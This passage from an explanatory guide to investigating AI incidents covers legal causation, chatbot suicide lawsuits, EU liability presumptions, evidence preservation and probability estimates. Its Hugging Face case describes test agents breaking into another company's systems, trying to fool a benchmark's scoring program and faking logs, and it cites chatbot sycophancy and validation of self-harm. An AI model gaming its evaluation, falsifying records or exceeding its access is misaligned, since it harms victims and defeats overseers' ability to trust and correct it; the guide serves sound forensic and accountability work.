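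The answer should therefore always include the standard used to reach it. "The agent may have contributed, on the standard for reporting" commits the company to much less than "the agent contributed", which a reader can interpret in any of eight ways.

### When a human act breaks the chain

Even a but-for cause can be too remote for liability. Liability also requires what lawyers call legal cause or proximate cause, and much of the argument about it concerns people who acted between the original conduct and the harm. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré traced causation back only as far as a free, deliberate and informed act. On their view, if a painter leaves a ladder outside and a burglar climbs it, the burglar, rather than the painter, caused the theft.

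Many courts now ask instead whether the later act was foreseeable, or whether it was the risk that made the earlier conduct careless. A burglar's choice to break in does not excuse the firm that fitted a faulty lock, since people buy locks to keep burglars out. In a suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI relies on foreseeability in its defense, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

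Someone who approves an AI output is rarely a free and informed actor in Hart and Honoré's sense. The dispatcher who accepted "low" was not trying to delay an ambulance, and if the transcript had lost a crucial word, the dispatcher may not have known it was missing. The supplier built the agent so that dispatchers would accept its proposals, which makes their acceptance highly foreseeable.

Approval could break the causal chain if the dispatcher knew that the ranking was wrong and accepted it anyway. If the dispatcher would have chosen "low" without any help, the agent's proposal made no difference, so there was no causal chain for the approval to break. The first defence requires evidence of what the dispatcher knew that night, and the second requires evidence of how dispatchers rank similar calls when no agent is advising them.

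In most other cases, the approval affects how a court divides the damages between the ambulance service and its supplier, but it doesn't stop either from counting as a cause.

### The suits over chatbots and suicide

Suicide is the hardest intervening act for courts to classify. They traditionally treated it as a deliberate choice that ended an earlier wrongdoer's responsibility, except in cases such as when the wrongdoer had a duty to prevent the death or had caused the person to lose self-control. Families who sue chatbot companies have to overcome that tradition.

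In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died earlier that year. She argued that the app's design had harmed him because it gave characters human mannerisms, did not confirm users' ages, and did not let users screen out indecent content. She also argued that she would have kept him off the app if she had known about the dangers. The defence replied that she had not alleged that she habitually monitored his technology or read warnings, implying that a warning would have changed nothing.

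Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She knew of no authority requiring a plaintiff to plead a history of heeding warnings, and she reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. A judge has to assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so she made no finding about what caused Setzer's death. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* identifies the First Amendment as another obstacle. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech, but if higher courts decide that it is protected speech, most such claims would probably fail whatever the evidence on causation.

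Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT systematically isolated him from his family. Courthouse News quotes their central claim, that the product was "functioning exactly as designed" when it validated his most self-destructive thoughts. On this theory, an investigator who searched the logs for a malfunction would find none.

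OpenAI answered that November that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It cited risk factors that predated his use of the product by several years and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Futurism quotes the filing's fallback argument that, to the extent that anything caused the harm, Adam's misuse of ChatGPT "caused or contributed to" it. Lawyers routinely plead in the alternative like this, but the company used a looser phrase for Adam's conduct than for its own product.

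Adam's earlier risk factors would be a strong argument against ChatGPT's contribution if they showed that he would have died when he did without it. Their existence alone does not show this. In Scalia's example, the poisoned man was already ill, but the poison still counted as a cause of his death. The 100 referrals help OpenAI argue that the product was reasonably safe, but a chatbot can recommend help and also weaken a person's wish to seek it. Investigators would need the whole conversation to tell whether ChatGPT did both.

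The parents also face a difficulty, because a chat log records what ChatGPT wrote but not what Adam would have done without it. In a newer case, Charbel Habib told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his 15-year-old son's sessions with ChatGPT. That is good evidence of what the boy was exposed to, but much weaker evidence of how it affected him.

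No verdict has tested these arguments in either case. Garcia's case ended in a settlement in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the companies settled several other families' suits "in principle" at the same time.

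At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the coordination of 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that there were about two dozen by July and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. On December 1, KQED still called it an open question whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

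Coordinating the suits helps with questions they share. *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP*, an update from the plaintiff-side Tech Justice Law Project, gives the example of whether the model GPT-4o was a defective product. A finding about causation in one death is harder to apply to another. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that causation will be the deciding issue in the negligence and wrongful-death claims, and that these claims will depend heavily on the facts of each case.

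State governments have avoided some of this difficulty by alleging deception. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints describe suicides and violence as examples of harm, but a state can generally prove deception without proving that the product caused any particular death.

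### Where the EU shifts the burden of proof

The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes causation easier to prove. It holds manufacturers liable for harm from defective products whether or not they were careless, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Products that reach the market before its start date stay under the 1985 directive it replaces.

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

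- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to. To get the order, the claimant first has to present enough facts to make the claim plausible.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. The directive's preamble includes products that lack logging functions required by law.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage.

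Once a claimant establishes a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the claimant only has to show that the defect or link is likely. One example in the preamble is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

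Suppose the caller's family sues the software company in 2030, and the company defies a court order to hand over the trace. The court presumes that the agent was defective. A presumed defect seems likely to count as an established one, though courts may have to settle this. If it does, the court can also presume causation, because a death after a late ambulance is what one would expect from an agent that ranks urgent calls too low. The company would then have to prove that the delay made no difference, perhaps with medical evidence that the illness was already beyond treatment.

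The outcome is less certain for a company that never stored the trace. The duty to disclose covers only evidence at the company's disposal, but if the law required the agent to keep logs, their absence may trigger the presumption of defect.

The directive applies to the software company as the manufacturer. A claim against the ambulance service for using the agent carelessly would fall under national law, usually without these presumptions.

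### Whether a report becomes an admission

Even if a company's lawyers accept that reporting and liability use different tests, they may still advise silence because a plaintiff could show a jury the report. American rules of evidence generally let one side use the other side's own statements against it. Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight states' complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about the Hugging Face hack, and that Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

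Regulators mostly respond with disclaimers. Under the FDA's device rule, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused or contributed to the event, and the company may deny that it did. The European Commission's template for general-purpose models takes the same approach. A disclaimer stops a plaintiff from presenting the filing as a confession, but the plaintiff can still use the facts in the report, and can use its date to show what the company knew. If the dispatch agent ranks another urgent call too low a month later, the first report will help prove that the supplier had been warned. The supplier would have known the same thing without filing, but that would have been harder to prove.

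A safe harbour offers more protection by keeping a document out of court or limiting the penalties that can follow from it. Congress has barred parties from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. A 2005 law similarly protects much of what American hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations. However, injured people can lose access to the best account of what happened to them. A sensible compromise protects the analysis and leaves the original records available to both sides. In the ambulance case, that would protect the supplier's written theory of the failure, while both sides could still use the trace.

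The White House task force proposed 12 months of relief, which is narrower because it would not bind a bereaved family or a state attorney general.

The objection applies most to long reports that speculate about cause, and much less to a short first notice. Expert testimony that heroin was a "contributing factor" was not enough in *Burrage*, and a supplier's statement that its agent "may have contributed" would help a plaintiff even less. Withholding information also carries legal risks. Cruise paid its criminal fine for leaving facts out of a report, and under the EU directive a company that withholds evidence may have to disprove the defect. The supplier's lawyers would do better to cut speculation from the notice than to delay it.

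## Secure the evidence and identify the system

Evidence about an AI system can disappear within minutes of an incident. The next request may overwrite the memory the model was using, and an engineer who restarts the software can erase more. On the Friday night of the ambulance call, the night manager has to make sure that somebody can still find out on Monday why the agent proposed "low", but doesn't have to explain it that night.

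### The first hours

The ambulance service and its supplier can take these steps before anyone has a theory of the failure:

1. Stop the harm from continuing, and change as little as possible in doing so. The dispatchers can go back to ranking calls themselves while the agent stays installed. Nobody should restart, reinstall or update it.
2. Copy the logs and the configuration, including the trace of the fatal call, the standing instructions the software company gave the model and the settings in force that night. Whoever makes the copy notes the time and computes a hash, a short string calculated from a file that will no longer match if anyone alters the file.
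3. Freeze the model version. The software company keeps a working copy of the agent as it ran that night. It also asks the firm that supplies the language model which version answered, and asks that firm to keep the version available.
4. Save the outside data that the agent read. Here that is mainly the protocol it retrieved, in the edition the library held at the time. For an agent that browses the web, it means archived copies of the pages.
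5. Write down who holds what, and ask each holder in writing to suspend routine deletion. The call recording may sit with a telephone company and the vehicle positions with a tracking contractor.
6. Put all the times on one clock.

The last step, checking the clocks, is easy to skip. Suppose the trace shows the agent proposing "low" at 23:14:20, and the dispatch computer shows the dispatcher accepting at 23:14:05. By these timestamps, the dispatcher accepted the proposal 15 seconds before the agent made it. If someone checks both machines against a reference clock that night and finds the dispatch computer 40 seconds slow, the acceptance came at 23:14:45. The dispatcher had 25 seconds to think about the proposal, which matters to anyone asking how carefully a human reviewed it. A month later the offset may have changed, and nobody will be able to work out what it was that night.

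In step 2, the most fragile records should come first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in an AI system by how fast it decays. The memory of the chips running the model is lost first, followed by the full prompt the model received, network traffic in transit and the memory of the host machines. Logs, the document library and the agent's saved traces last longer, and the model's weights and training data are the most stable. By the time the ambulance service hears of the death, the first four are probably gone unless the software was already recording them, and recovering chip memory afterwards is mostly an aspiration. The realistic priorities on Friday night are therefore the logs and the protocol library, and the library is more urgent if the supplier refreshes it overnight.

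Logs also expire. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing. Thirty days is enough for a death discovered the same night, but some incidents surface much later. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed actions its models had taken during tests in May and August. A developer may keep its own test records longer than customers' data, but a customer who discovered a problem after the same delay might find that the provider had deleted its copy.

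The service has to contact its supplier in any case. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities, and takes on the provider's reporting duties if it cannot reach the provider. The service can use that first call to ask the supplier to preserve the records, which takes almost no extra effort.

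### Fixing the system and preserving it

The software company may have dozens of other ambulance services using the same agent that night. If the agent is fetching an outdated protocol, a quick repair could save someone's life the next day, but it could also remove the best evidence of what went wrong on Friday.

Article 73(6) of the AI Act, in the text published by the European Commission, requires a provider that has reported a serious incident to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But the provider must inform the authorities before it performs "any investigation which involves altering the AI system" in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

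Read literally, the ban covers investigations, such as changing a component to see whether the error goes away. Whether it also covers repairs is less clear, since the same paragraph requires corrective action. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) takes a broad view, listing software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes to the components involved as possible alterations, along with overwriting data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. This is only a draft, but a provider would be unwise to rely on the narrower reading, because complying with the broader one takes little effort.

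Informing the authority before changing the system adds little delay because the provider doesn't have to wait for permission. The authority has seven days after receiving the report to take its own measures, and waiting that long would leave a dangerous fault in place. On Friday night, the software company can copy the running version, send an incomplete first report that describes the planned change, and then release the repair to everyone.

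Article 73(6) restricts only the provider. The ambulance service could damage the evidence just as much by changing its settings or reloading the protocol library, so the software company should ask it not to do either.

Switching the agent off stops the harm and leaves the software unchanged, so people rarely have to choose between safety and evidence. The exception is a system that must keep running, such as software controlling a ventilator. Engineers may have to repair it before they can make a full copy, in which case they should at least record what they changed and when.

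OpenAI did both early in the Hugging Face incident. On July 5, 2026, its responders found that agents under test had taken control of an internal software service. According to OpenAI's technical report, the responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials that day.

### What to ask for

A general request for "the logs" tends to produce the conversation and little else. Ezell and colleagues start from the possible causes and work back to the records that could test them. They divide the causes into three groups:

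- System factors come from training and design, and stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, standing instructions and the code around the model.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular use. The task may be ambiguous, a tool may be unavailable, or a web page may contain a planted instruction.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled what it had. It may have overlooked an input, misunderstood it, chosen badly or carried out a good choice incorrectly. The term describes behaviour and does not assume that the agent thinks as a person does.

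One failure can involve a cognitive error, a system factor and a contextual factor. Suppose the caller said "he's gone grey" and the transcript contained those words, but the agent ignored them. That is a cognitive error. The agent may have ignored them because the software company had instructed it to rank calls by the first symptom mentioned, which is a system factor. The caller may also have mentioned a sore back first, which is a contextual factor. The company can change its instructions but not the order in which frightened people speak, so the grouping helps show who can fix each problem.

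The records fall into three categories as well. In the ambulance case, the requests would look like this:

| Ask for | What it includes | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Inputs and outputs of every component, any written reasoning by the model, times and identifiers | Whether the right words and the right protocol reached the model, and what the model did with them |
| System documentation and access | Exact version, change log, settings such as the random seed, and a way to run the same version | Whether a recent change introduced the fault |
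| Tool information | Name and version of each tool, what it returned, its state before and after, any errors | Whether the protocol search failed or returned an old edition |

The model's written reasoning is especially valuable because it can bear on all three groups of causes. Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the output. A line such as "caller reports back pain, low priority" is a good lead, but someone still has to test whether the agent would have ranked the call differently if the caller had not reported back pain.

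Change logs deserve more attention than they usually get. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause this, though each had looked beneficial on its own. The following month, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations after someone modified its standing instructions. An investigator who tested the underlying Grok model without those instructions would probably have found nothing wrong.

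Much of this material is sensitive. An emergency call contains medical details, and the standing instructions may be a trade secret. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and keeping complete ones for investigators who request them. The exact version number is rarely sensitive, so it belongs in the report.

Even complete logs can leave out something important. If an agent works through a browser, its logs may consist of screen snapshots, which won't show what a user agreed to in an earlier session. In the ambulance case, the trace might not show that a supervisor had switched off a warning the week before.

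### What each level of access can support

Nobody in the ambulance case will get everything in the table. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented fraud case, the provider, the firm and the regulator reached different levels of confidence because each could use different methods.

An investigator with full access has the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer built the model. They can compare the weights with a known good copy, search for hidden triggers or estimate which training examples produced a behaviour. Even these methods give indications rather than proof. They are often approximate in large models, and an outsider may be unable to repeat them.

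With partial access, an investigator has logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool records but can't see inside the model. They can trace a bad document from the library into the prompt and on to the harmful action, and can replay the parts of the system they control. This often shows how a failure moved through the system, but it doesn't explain why the model reacted as it did to its input.

An investigator who can see only inputs and outputs, like the regulator in the fraud case, can test the system repeatedly and gather statistics. This may show that the product behaves dangerously, but usually not why.

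The ambulance service and the software company together have partial access, which is enough to identify several possible faults from the trace, such as a garbled transcript or an outdated protocol. But if the language model received the right words and the right protocol and still proposed "low", they need help from the firm that supplies the model to explain why.

They also need it to confirm which model they are dealing with. The firm may have updated the model since Friday's call, so someone who tests the agent on Monday may be testing a different system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an observed behaviour to the exact version, configuration and retrieved data behind it. No standard mechanism for this exists. The nearest substitute is a dated written statement from the model's supplier, requested early, although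 the service would have to take it on trust. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present their whole workflow as a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated on a body of real investigations.

### How OpenAI learned that the attacker was its own

Full access is of little use to an organisation that doesn't know to look, as the Hugging Face incident showed. OpenAI held the best evidence of the July 2026 break-in because it was running the agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym, but it didn't discover that it had any evidence until a week after the attack ended.

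| Date in 2026 | What happened | What anyone could say about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI traces an alert in its research network to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | There is no attack on Hugging Face yet |
| July 9–13 | The actions that Hugging Face later reconstructs | Nothing public |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access | Nothing public |
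| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | An AI agent system, model unknown |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected | The same |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by agents in an ExploitGym run | OpenAI sees no connection with Hugging Face |
| July 20 | The two companies compare credentials | Probably OpenAI's agents |
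| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | OpenAI's models |

Hugging Face could tell quickly that the attack involved AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions across many short-lived computing environments, apparently run by software built for security research. Staff used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and did in hours what would usually take days. Safety filters on the commercial models they tried first blocked the attack commands, because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on the company's own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log also stayed within the company. An organisation that expects to investigate this kind of incident should test a model for the job beforehand.

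In its disclosure, Hugging Face was careful about what it did not know, but its guesses were too narrow. It suggested that the model was either a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. Both guesses assumed that someone had sent the agents to attack, but the attack came from a developer's own test.

OpenAI made a similar mistake on July 17. It asked whether it was a victim, but nothing in its report suggests that it also asked whether it was the source. It could probably have found out the same day by searching its test records for Hugging Face's name. Outside investigators later estimated that by the afternoon of July 11, about 60% of the messages and files the agents were exchanging concerned the attack.

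Ordinary identifiers linked OpenAI's agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes the irony that OpenAI learned it was responsible by asking for the credentials to be revoked. If the responders had emptied the storage account to contain the damage, they would have lost the files that made the match possible.

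An investigator trying to work out whose AI system did something may learn more from account names, credentials and server addresses than from analyzing how the model behaves, since nobody identified the agents by their style or skill.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, after the June alert and the July 5 discovery. OpenAI also reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents communicating with one another. The company had the evidence, but the people who needed to connect it did not have all the information.

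The published timelines also show why a single clock matters. The Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) starts at 02:28 UTC on July 9, which was still the evening of July 8 in California. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to July 11–13, because the earlier actions were preparation. Willison, working from a conference talk, puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on July 16, while OpenAI's later report gives July 17. These differences don't change who was responsible, but they could matter a good deal in a case that depended on a two-day deadline.

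### What outside investigators saw in six days

OpenAI then let outsiders examine the evidence. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

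They had more access than Hugging Face but less than OpenAI. They read about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and questioned nine researchers. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The agents' reasoning changed the account of why they did it. Hugging Face had inferred from their actions that they wanted to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI (2026) said much the same in its public statement of July 21. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring program. The victim would see almost the same behavior in either case.

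The investigators also clarified which system was involved. In its first statement, OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and mentioned a pre-release model without naming it. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents to the pre-release model. A week after its first statement, OpenAI described that model as a research prototype never intended for release. Someone who relied only on what was public on July 21 could easily have blamed the wrong product. OpenAI's own inventory was still incomplete on July 29, when it found and shut down another version from the same family of models.

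The investigators could not run the prototype because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. This was understandable, since the model had just broken into another company, but it meant that nobody could test the preserved evidence. According to The Decoder, METR argues that independent investigators need to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. Whoever freezes a model should therefore decide at the same time who may run the frozen copy, and in what isolated setting.

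The choice of which records to hand over also affects the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit it added an overlapping set of 1,196, using a simpler search for agents that had touched the main message board. To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the board. An investigator can use the same check in a much smaller case, for example by picking ten calls from the telephone records and checking whether each has a trace.

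Three people could not read that much material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they are not confident that they would have caught a lie. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI supplied.

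For anyone who relies on a trace, the investigators' most troubling finding is that agents had faked some of the logs. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, showed a different command from the one the agent had run. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the cases they found were small tests like this, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the scoring program rather than human readers. The investigators know that their search missed some instances, including one by the agent that started the main message board, and more skilful falsification would have been harder to find.

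The archive of messages raises a similar doubt. By July 19, agents had gained enough control of the surrounding systems to make editing it feasible, and OpenAI copied it on July 20. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone altered the archive in a way that matters, but they cannot rule it out. An earlier copy, or logs set up in advance that the agents could not change, would have removed most of that doubt.

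The best protection after the event is a second record that the agent could not write to. Hugging Face had one. It recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine they had been using, and matched the actions in them to its own platform's logs. The ambulance service has several, because the agent does not control the call recording or the vehicle positions. Comparing the records is useful even if nobody suspects the dispatch agent of deceit. If the caller says "chest" on the recording and the transcript in the trace has "test", an investigator can find the error within a minute by listening to the call, but cannot find it by reading the trace alone.

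## Estimate whether the harm would have happened anyway

Suppose the records from Friday night show that the agent should have ranked the call high. Whether that mistake contributed to the death still depends on two things outside the agent: whether a high ranking would have changed the dispatcher's decision, and whether a faster ambulance would have saved the caller.

Nobody can rerun Friday night, so the ambulance service can at best estimate the probability that the harm would have happened anyway. It can get a rough estimate within a day or two.

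### Choosing what to compare with

Nobody can say whether the caller would have died anyway until someone specifies what would have happened instead. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, call this alternative the "counterfactual foil". Their example is a woman who takes two aspirins for a headache. She might otherwise have taken none, taken three, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. The aspirins may have made a difference compared with one of these alternatives but not another.

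For the dispatch agent, there are three obvious alternatives:

- No AI. The dispatcher ranks the call alone.
- A correctly working AI. The agent proposes "high", and the dispatcher decides whether to accept.
- The previous procedure, which in this case was a printed questionnaire.

If the questionnaire would also have ranked the call low, the agent left the caller no worse off than the old procedure would have, even though a working agent might have saved them. Someone deciding whether the service was wrong to buy the agent needs the comparison with the questionnaire, while someone looking for a defect needs the one with a working agent. The comparison with the dispatcher alone is closest to what most people mean when they ask whether the AI made a difference.

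A company will tend to choose the comparison that makes it look best. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old who was crossing the street in a school zone in Santa Monica. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) records that the car was empty. First responders reported no injuries. According to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Admits One of Their Robotaxi's Hit a Child in California*, Waymo said its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It compared this with a "fully attentive human driver", who by Waymo's own modelling would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

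The child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) cautions that a driver who expected children there might have been doing 10 mph and stopped in time, and so might a robotaxi with more cautious software. Even if Waymo's figure is correct, it doesn't show whether better software would have avoided the collision.

### From death rates to a probability

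The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) shows how to estimate it from rates.

Suppose doctors advise that out of 100 callers like this one, 70 die if the ambulance is slow and 50 die if it is fast. This caller died after a slow ambulance, so they are among the 70. Of those 70, 20 would have lived with a fast ambulance, so the probability that this caller would have lived without the delay, called the probability of necessity, is 20/70, or about 0.29. Dividing by all 100 callers gives 0.20, which is too low because it counts the 30 who survive even when the ambulance is slow.

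The same calculation is usually written with the relative risk (RR), the death rate with the cause divided by the death rate without it. Here RR is 70/50, or 1.4, and

PN = 1 − 1/RR = 0.29

The first of the formula's two assumptions is that there is no *confounding*, meaning that the patients who got slow ambulances were otherwise as ill as those who got fast ones. Ordinary dispatch records badly violate this assumption because dispatchers send slow ambulances to people who seem less ill. A simple comparison could even make slow ambulances look safer. The service should instead look for calls that were delayed for reasons unrelated to the patient, such as every nearby vehicle being busy.

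The second assumption is *monotonicity*. Here it means that a slow ambulance never saves anyone whom a fast one would have killed. Without it, Tian and Pearl can give only a range:

1 − 1/RR ≤ PN ≤ (chance of no harm without the cause) / (chance of harm with the cause)

The lower limit can't fall below 0, and the upper limit can't exceed 1. In the ambulance case, 50 callers in 100 survive with a fast ambulance. At most, all 50 are among the 70 who die with a slow one, so the upper limit is 50/70, or 0.71. The true value could be that high only if, out of every 100 callers, fast ambulances killed 30 who would have survived a wait. Ambulance crashes and crew mistakes don't kill that many people, so the true value is probably close to 0.29. Monotonicity is a less safe assumption for, say, an AI system that recommends a drug, since the drug may cure some patients and kill others.

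### Adding the dispatcher

These figures cover only the link from the ambulance to the death. Suppose the dispatcher, working alone, would have ranked this call high 70% of the time. If the two links are independent, the chance that the agent contributed to the death is 0.7 × 0.29, or 0.20. If we don't assume monotonicity, the chance is between 0.20 and 0.50.

The answer depends on which comparison is used. The table assumes that dispatchers accept a "high" proposal 95% of the time and that the questionnaire would have ranked 40% of such calls high.

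| Compared with | Chance of a "high" ranking | Chance that the agent contributed | Range without monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher alone | 70% | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| A correctly working agent | 95% | 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.68 |
| The old questionnaire | 40% | 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.29 |

Splitting the chain into links can narrow the estimate. The overall death rates, 70% after the agent's "low" and 56% with the dispatcher alone, give only a range of 0.20 to 0.63. Dawid and colleagues show that data on an intermediate step can lower the upper limit, which here falls to 0.50. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends the idea to cases where investigators know only part of the causal structure.

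The independence assumption may not hold, though. Suppose that half of such calls are obvious emergencies, which the dispatcher would always rank high, and half are subtle ones, which the dispatcher would rank high 40% of the time, so the average is still 70%. If speed mostly helps the obvious cases, with a probability of necessity of 0.50 against 0.07 for the subtle ones, the chance of contribution rises to 0.26, but it falls to 0.14 if those two probabilities are swapped.

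The calculation also assumes that a "high" ranking would have brought an ambulance quickly. The service can check this in minutes from its vehicle positions. If no free ambulance was close enough, the ranking made no difference and the other estimates don't matter.

### Why courts look for a doubling of risk

If an exposure doubles the risk of a disease, half of the cases among exposed people would not have occurred without it. A relative risk of 2 therefore means a probability of necessity of 50%, and at any higher relative risk, the exposure more likely than not caused a given case. Some American courts use this threshold as a test. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) cites a 2004 federal decision in California that required a doubling of risk to prove that silicone breast implants had caused a particular plaintiff's disease.

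The slow ambulance, with a relative risk of 1.4, fails this test. But a relative risk below 2 does not prove that the probability is below 50%, as Dawid and colleagues point out. If there is no confounding, a relative risk above 2 is enough to put the probability above 50%, even without monotonicity. Below 2, the formula gives only a lower limit unless monotonicity holds.

*Causality and Association* (2007) discusses how the formula can also miss harms that happen sooner than they otherwise would have. Suppose a study counts deaths within a year, and slow ambulances cause some patients to die in March instead of December. The yearly count stays the same, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, even though the slow ambulances contributed to those deaths by bringing them forward nine months.

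A more basic objection is that a group's rates may not apply to each person in it. Dawid and colleagues give an example in which a treatment doubles the overall recovery rate, from 18% to 36%. It raises recovery from 12% to 60% in half the patients and lowers it from 24% to 12% in the other half. For a patient who took the treatment and recovered, the overall rates imply a probability of at least 0.5 that the treatment was the cause. If we know the patient belongs to the first half, the probability is at least 0.8. For a patient in the second half, it could be anything from 0 to 1. The ambulance service should therefore use rates for callers of similar age with similar symptoms, though a closer match will leave fewer past cases to draw on.

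Tian and Pearl give a contrived example of how far the simple formula can go wrong. A man dies after choosing to take a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, so the formula gives a probability of necessity of 0.125. But outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users die and 28 of 1,000 non-users do. At the trial's rate of 14 in 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 people would die if none of them took the drug. The non-users already account for all 28 deaths, so both users who died would have survived without the drug, and the probability of necessity is 1.

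The rates are still useful. A doctor who says that this caller "would probably have died anyway" is also relying on what happened to other patients, usually without counting them. It is better to give the range and the group it came from. Dawid and colleagues have no solution, though, for a judge who must decide on the balance of probabilities when the best evidence puts the probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

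### Estimating the human link

Sometimes investigators don't need to estimate whether a person could have prevented the harm. Hoffmann describes crashes in which a car's driver-assistance system handed control back less than one second before impact, too late for any driver to do much.

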